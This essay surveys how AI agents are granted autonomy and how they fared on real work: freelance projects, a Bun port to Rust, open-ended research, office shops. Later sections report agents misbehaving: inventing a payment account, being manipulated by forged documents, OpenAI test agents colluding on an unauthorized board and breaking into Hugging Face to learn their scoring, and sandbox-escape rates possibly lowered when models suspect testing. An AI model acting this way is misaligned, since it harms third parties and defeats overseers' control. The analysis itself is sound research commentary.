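|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator: directs the work and calls on the agent | Do one limited task when a person calls it |
| 2 | Collaborator: plans and works alongside the agent | Give advice, while people act |
| 3 | Consultant: gives feedback while the agent leads | Act under supervision, with approval, reversibility or a way to limit harm |
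| 4 | Approver: resolves obstacles and approves consequential actions | Pursue a goal within fixed limits, without approval for each action |
| 5 | Observer: can only watch or switch the agent off | Make decisions within policies that people set beforehand |

The same level number can mean very different things on different scales. At level 4, Feng and colleagues have a person approve consequential actions, while Zheng and colleagues let the agent take irreversible actions without approval. A company that permits "level 4 agents" therefore has to specify which scale it means.

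Both proposals separate autonomy from ability, so a capable agent may have to ask before every action, and a weak one may run unattended on a simple task. Whether any fully autonomous agents are in operation yet depends on the definition. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) states that none are, but by Feng and colleagues' definition, a developer could make a weak agent fully autonomous by removing every control except the off switch.

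*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software security, sets the highest permitted level for each class of action instead of for the whole agent. It also counts an approver as oversight only if that person meets set conditions. Setting levels by action fits the delegation rule better, since the same agent may draft an invoice, where a mistake costs little, and pay it, where a mistake could cost thousands. People already divide control within a task. In coding sessions that Anthropic analysed, they made about 70 per cent of the decisions about what to do but only 20 per cent of those about how to do it.

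Feng and colleagues also propose a way to measure how much help an agent needs. The agent first attempts a set of tasks alone. If it falls short of a target success rate, a person begins to approve or reject its actions, then gives more guidance in each later round until the agent reaches the target. The method does not specify the target, but a user could set it with the delegation rule. An agent that succeeds 58 per cent of the time alone and 93 per cent with approvals could then work unattended up to the final check when a mistake costs $1,000, but would need the approvals when a mistake costs $10,000. The calculation would also have to include the cost of the approvals, which would raise the target somewhat.

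## What happened when people delegated real work

Anyone who applies the delegation rule needs to know how often an agent succeeds at the work in question. Benchmark scores are only a rough guide, because researchers tend to choose tasks that a program can score, so work that somebody paid for or needed is a better test.

### Freelance projects

*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 finished projects, mostly from freelancers on Upwork, in fields such as architecture, product design, video and data analysis. The median project had taken a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent receives the client's brief and files and must produce the finished work. Human evaluators compare the result with the professional's version and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that meet this standard.

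The best rate on the index, which the Center for AI Safety runs with the data company Scale AI, was 2.5 per cent at its release in October 2025. The best rate had reached 15.8 per cent by July 2026, according to the Center's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. Claude Fable 5.2 led the 10 November ranking with 41.3 per cent, according to a Dutch news report, Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026).

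| | Best agent | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | 38 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 |

Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra followed in November with 21.3 and 20.8 per cent, so the record depends on a single model. The Center says the best score doubles every three months, but that pace can't last long because it would take the score past 100 per cent within four months.

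Some of the increase comes from better conditions. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 per project. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and agents had up to 24 hours and more than 30 professional applications. A second agent also reviewed the work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision.

Scale AI's *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* had three evaluators judge each project and reports that they agreed 94.4 per cent of the time. If that figure comes from the agents tested at launch, it is weaker evidence of reliable grading than it seems, because nearly all of those agents' work failed. Two evaluators who each passed 2.5 per cent of projects at random would agree 95 per cent of the time.

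### Why the projects failed

Most of the early failures look like a lack of skill. Scale AI found poor quality in 45.6 per cent of failed projects, incomplete work in 35.7 per cent, faulty files in 17.6 per cent and inconsistencies in 14.8 per cent, such as a house whose design changed from one view to another. A project could have several faults, and the same fault could have different causes. An agent may leave a video unfinished because it lost track of the brief or because it could not edit video. According to Welingelichte Kringen, the hardest projects by November were those with many files that have to fit together. Consistency may therefore matter more now that individual files have improved.

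The Center also tried to calculate time horizons from the index but could not, because the success rate did not fall as projects took people longer. If anything, it rose slightly. Current models cannot transcribe a piece of music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours. With so few successes, a gentle decline could have gone unnoticed, but the results showed nothing like the steep fall METR finds on software tasks. A time horizon measured on software is therefore a poor guide to which freelance projects an agent can complete.

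One project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a convincing picture made with an image generator, but its 3D model was malformed. A client who looked only at the picture would have accepted the work. An automated judge built by the Center often made this kind of error. It passed 17.9 per cent of GPT-5.5's projects, while people passed 6.25 per cent, so at least 65 per cent of the work it accepted was not good enough.

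Even a success rate of 41.3 per cent may not save the client money. If a run used the full $150 allowed for Fable 5, an agent would need to succeed 75 per cent of the time to break even on a $200 project, assuming that checking its work was free and always accurate. On a project at the average price of $633, it would need to succeed 24 per cent of the time.

The index also leaves out much of what freelancers do. Mazeika and colleagues excluded projects that require talking to the client, and Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, argue that the remaining tasks are too self-contained for a high score to mean that agents can do whole jobs. Their organization, Epoch AI, later gave six models real tasks from its own work. None met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

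Clients seem to be using AI for part of the work and people for the rest. In a survey in PYMNTS's *The Wage to Wallet™ Index*, 36.6 per cent of digital freelancers had been asked to fix or finish work produced by AI, and 28.7 per cent had been asked to lower their rates because AI could do the work more cheaply. Still, 45 per cent had more work than a year earlier and only 15 per cent had less.

### Porting Bun to Rust

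Agents did much better on a very large software project. Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for building and running JavaScript software, used agents to translate it from the programming language Zig to Rust. One engineer supervised the translation, which took 11 days. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) discloses that Anthropic owns Bun and employs him, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the work.

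The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how Sumner divided the work among four copies of the code, with 16 Claude agents working on each. The 64 agents translated 535,496 lines in about two days, and every change had to pass two reviews for faults. The finished translation did not yet compile into a working program. The compiler reported about 1,600 errors, which Claude fixed in about 12 hours.

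Sumner said that Claude Code had run on the Rust version of Bun since a release on 17 June and that hardly anyone had noticed. Willison (2026) inspected his own copy of Claude Code and found a version of Bun newer than any official release, which supports the claim. This is better evidence that the port works than that it is correct in every detail, because a program can run well for most users and still contain rare errors.

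Few projects suit agents as well as this one. The old program showed what the new one had to do, the compiler reported many of the mistakes, and Sumner could divide the work into pieces small enough that no agent had to follow a plan for 11 days. He still had to organize the work himself, and he regrouped the agents when an early arrangement ran too slowly.

### Research without a known answer

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) tested agents on work with no existing answer to copy. They gave agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to the machine-learning conference NeurIPS. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing. The researchers who wrote the papers then graded the results.

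The agents completed all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on either question, and the authors rejected both results. A further run on one of the papers with GPT-5.6 Sol ended similarly. Two papers are a small sample, and authors may be hard on an approach that differs from their own. Still, agents that had lost track of their plan early would be unlikely to finish six days of engineering. They seem to have lacked the judgement to choose experiments that would answer the question.

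This also helps explain why the Salesforce agent did better in its ten-day run, since it had a published result to aim for and a person to ask.

People working with a model can supply some of the missing judgement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by thezvi, quotes an exercise from Anthropic's safety testing in which experts used Claude Mythos 5.2 on two scientific problems. Graders estimated that without the model the work would have taken 15 working days, and 27 of the 32 participants said they could not have finished it in the 16 hours available. But Anthropic also found "subtle yet pervasive failures of judgment", such as overestimating how new a minor variation was.

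### Two real shops

Real customers add a difficulty that simulated vending tests mostly leave out, because they can talk the agent out of its plan.

In Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), Claude Sonnet 3.7 ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month and lost money. People from Andon Labs handled the stock. Claude found suppliers for unusual requests, but it sold metal cubes at a loss and for a time told customers to pay into an account it had invented. Staff also talked it into discounts. When one of them pointed out that nearly all its customers were staff, Claude said it would end the discount codes, then brought them back within days.

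The Wall Street Journal put a similar kiosk in its newsroom and described the result in *We Let AI Run Our Office Vending Machine* (2025). Reporters persuaded the agent to give away nearly all its stock, including a PlayStation 5. A later version added a second agent to manage the first, but a reporter used forged company documents to persuade both agents to make everything free again.

The discount codes were a failure of coherence, since Claude abandoned a plan it had just announced. The forged documents exposed a different weakness, because an agent that believes the company's board has ordered it to give away the stock follows its instructions consistently by doing so. The reporters were trying to break the kiosk, so their test was harsher than ordinary trade, but a shop open to the public would also attract such people. Both trials used models from 2025, and newer ones may be harder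 to fool.

### How much supervision remained

People who use agents for daily work still supervise them closely. In a study published in February 2026, Anthropic measured how long Claude Code works before it finishes, asks a question or is interrupted by the user. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds. The longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

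Anthropic contrasts this with METR's estimate of nearly five hours for Claude Opus 4.5 and concludes that models could handle more autonomy than people give them. The contrast is weak evidence because the two figures measure different things, as Anthropic acknowledges. An agent might do work that would take a human several hours in a 45-minute turn. Users may also have good reasons to keep turns short, since their tasks often have real consequences, unlike METR's.

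Better support comes from Anthropic's own staff. Between August and December 2025, Claude Code's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled, and the average number of times they intervened in a session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, which is still far from unattended work. Among users in general, the most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32 per cent of interruptions). Another 17 per cent came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much.

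Among actions taken through Anthropic's public API, 73 per cent appeared to have a person involved in some way. The share fell from 87 per cent for the simplest tasks to 67 per cent for the most complex, although harder work would seem to need more oversight. Anthropic suggests that approving each step becomes impractical when there are many steps, and that experienced users may both take on more complex work and allow more independence. Claude asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, which partly made up for the lower human involvement.

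OpenAI reported a similar dependence on people in September 2026. By mid-August its research organization was running 3.1 workdays of agent effort for every workday of human labour. But in the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Some of those interventions may have been unnecessary, so the agents might have completed some of these tasks without help.

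Researchers had also come to use agents more for technical support and for monitoring experiments, while high-level planning remained a minimal share of what the agents wrote. OpenAI says that people still decide which ideas to pursue. The agents in the study by Kirgis and colleagues failed at this part of research.

### Why the horizon on OpenAI's tasks looked so short

Ramez Naam drew a less favourable conclusion about OpenAI's research tasks in *Where's the 'intelligence explosion'?* (2026). By his reading, the length of task that the company's agents could complete 80 per cent of the time had stayed near 15 minutes, even as the length they could handle on benchmarks rose quickly.

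OpenAI grouped tasks by how long a person would need and says that success rates generally rose in several groups between January and July. This could happen even if the 80 per cent horizon hardly moved, because agents may have improved mainly on tasks of several hours while their success on short ones stayed near 80 per cent.

Researchers also choose what to delegate, and they are likely to delegate harder tasks as agents improve. Suppose that in January an agent succeeds on 80 per cent of the half-hour tasks it receives. By July it succeeds on 95 per cent of similar tasks, but half of its work is now harder half-hour tasks that researchers used to do themselves, and it succeeds on 65 per cent of those. Its overall success rate is still 80 per cent. A benchmark would show the improvement because its tasks stay the same.

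The human times may not be comparable either. METR's mostly come from people new to the task, while OpenAI's estimates may assume someone who knows its software well. If they do, a 15-minute task could take a newcomer between 75 minutes and four and a half hours, based on METR's comparison of maintainers with outside contractors. That would close much of the gap.

However, OpenAI counted tasks as successes even if a person had stepped in, which METR's tests do not allow, so the unaided horizon could be shorter than 15 minutes. An automated classifier also judged the outcomes, and OpenAI left out tasks whose outcome was uncertain. These figures describe how often agents satisfied the researchers who used them, rather than the agents' ability on a fixed set of tasks, so they may be more useful to a manager deciding what to delegate.

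### Incoherence as a safeguard

In 2023, agents seemed fairly safe because they tended to lose track of their plans. An agent that cannot follow a plan for a hundred steps cannot carry out a harmful plan of that length. METR's agent never obtained the student's login, for example, and thezvi considered Auto-GPT harmless for now.

Agents' incoherence protected people only against harm from long projects that needed many correct actions in a row. An agent that has lost track of its task can still delete a folder in one step, and it may be more likely to.

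That protection failed in July 2026, when agents that OpenAI was running in a test of their cybersecurity skills broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, over about three days. OpenAI described the attack in its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (August 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, published the same month, found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep isolated, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorized message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to find out how the test scored them.

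The agents of 2023, which often failed to brief even a single sub-agent properly, could not have sustained anything like this.

### Reliability or coherence?

One explanation is that the incident was a reliability failure. The agents had a legitimate task but pursued it beyond its limits, as other agents have done when they exploited faulty scoring programs. If so, developers can reduce the problem as they reduce other errors, through training, clearer limits and scaffolds that enforce those limits.

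Anthropic's later tests give this some support. The company put its models in more than 1,800 scenarios inside a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain an agent's actions. Most of the scenarios could be solved only by escaping. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports how often each model used credentials or files from outside:

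| Model | Share of scenarios |
|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 39% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 21% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3.3% |
| Claude Mythos 5.2 | 3.1% |

Mythos 5.2 had a low rate of violations even though it is the most capable of Anthropic's models at cybersecurity engineering, so greater ability need not bring more violations. But it was also more likely than earlier models to express suspicion that it was being tested, which Anthropic says makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. The low rate may be partly because it behaves better when it suspects a test.

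The other explanation is that greater coherence makes the same fault more dangerous. A coherent agent that misjudges the scope of its task pursues the mistake in a long, organized effort that a confused agent would soon have abandoned. Suppose an unauthorized project needs 100 correct steps in a row. By the compounding formula, an agent with 90 per cent step accuracy would complete it about three times in 100,000 attempts, and one with 99.9 per cent accuracy would complete it about nine times in ten. Mythos 5.2 broke out about a thirteenth as often as Mythos 5, which is far too small an improvement to offset an increase of that size.

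However, that increase in danger happens mostly once for a project of a given length. Raising step accuracy from 99.9 to 99.99 per cent would increase the chance of completing all 100 steps only from 90 to 99 per cent. Once agents usually complete the project, making violations rarer reduces the danger almost in proportion, though greater accuracy also lets agents complete longer projects. The calculation also assumes that agents act alone, while the agents in the July incident could use what others had found.

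Both explanations could be true, because one concerns how often an agent exceeds its instructions and the other how far it gets when it does. A useful experiment would give more and less coherent agents the same limit and the same temptation to cross it, then measure how often they crossed it and how far they got. It would also restate the limit partway through the run. If the violations then stopped, as GLM-5.1's did when Chen restored a missing rule to its summary, the agents had probably lost track of the limit. If the violations continued, the agents were probably ignoring it.

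Progress on the first of these is uneven. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, thezvi describes GPT-6.2 Astra as very good at hard problems but poor at working out what the user wanted, and says it often does more than the user asked. This is one blogger's assessment, not a measured rate, but such an agent would need firm limits even if it kept to a plan well.

OpenAI's response would help under either explanation, because it restricted what agents could reach instead of relying on their judgement. The company shut down the service that ran its training environments, then restored it with tighter restrictions and expanded its monitoring. It also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. In August, it confined Astra to more secure environments because of evidence that the model could hack. Within a week, the computing assigned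 to Astra-class models in the training work OpenAI analysed had fallen by 59 per cent, and other models were using about 85 per cent of the computing this freed.
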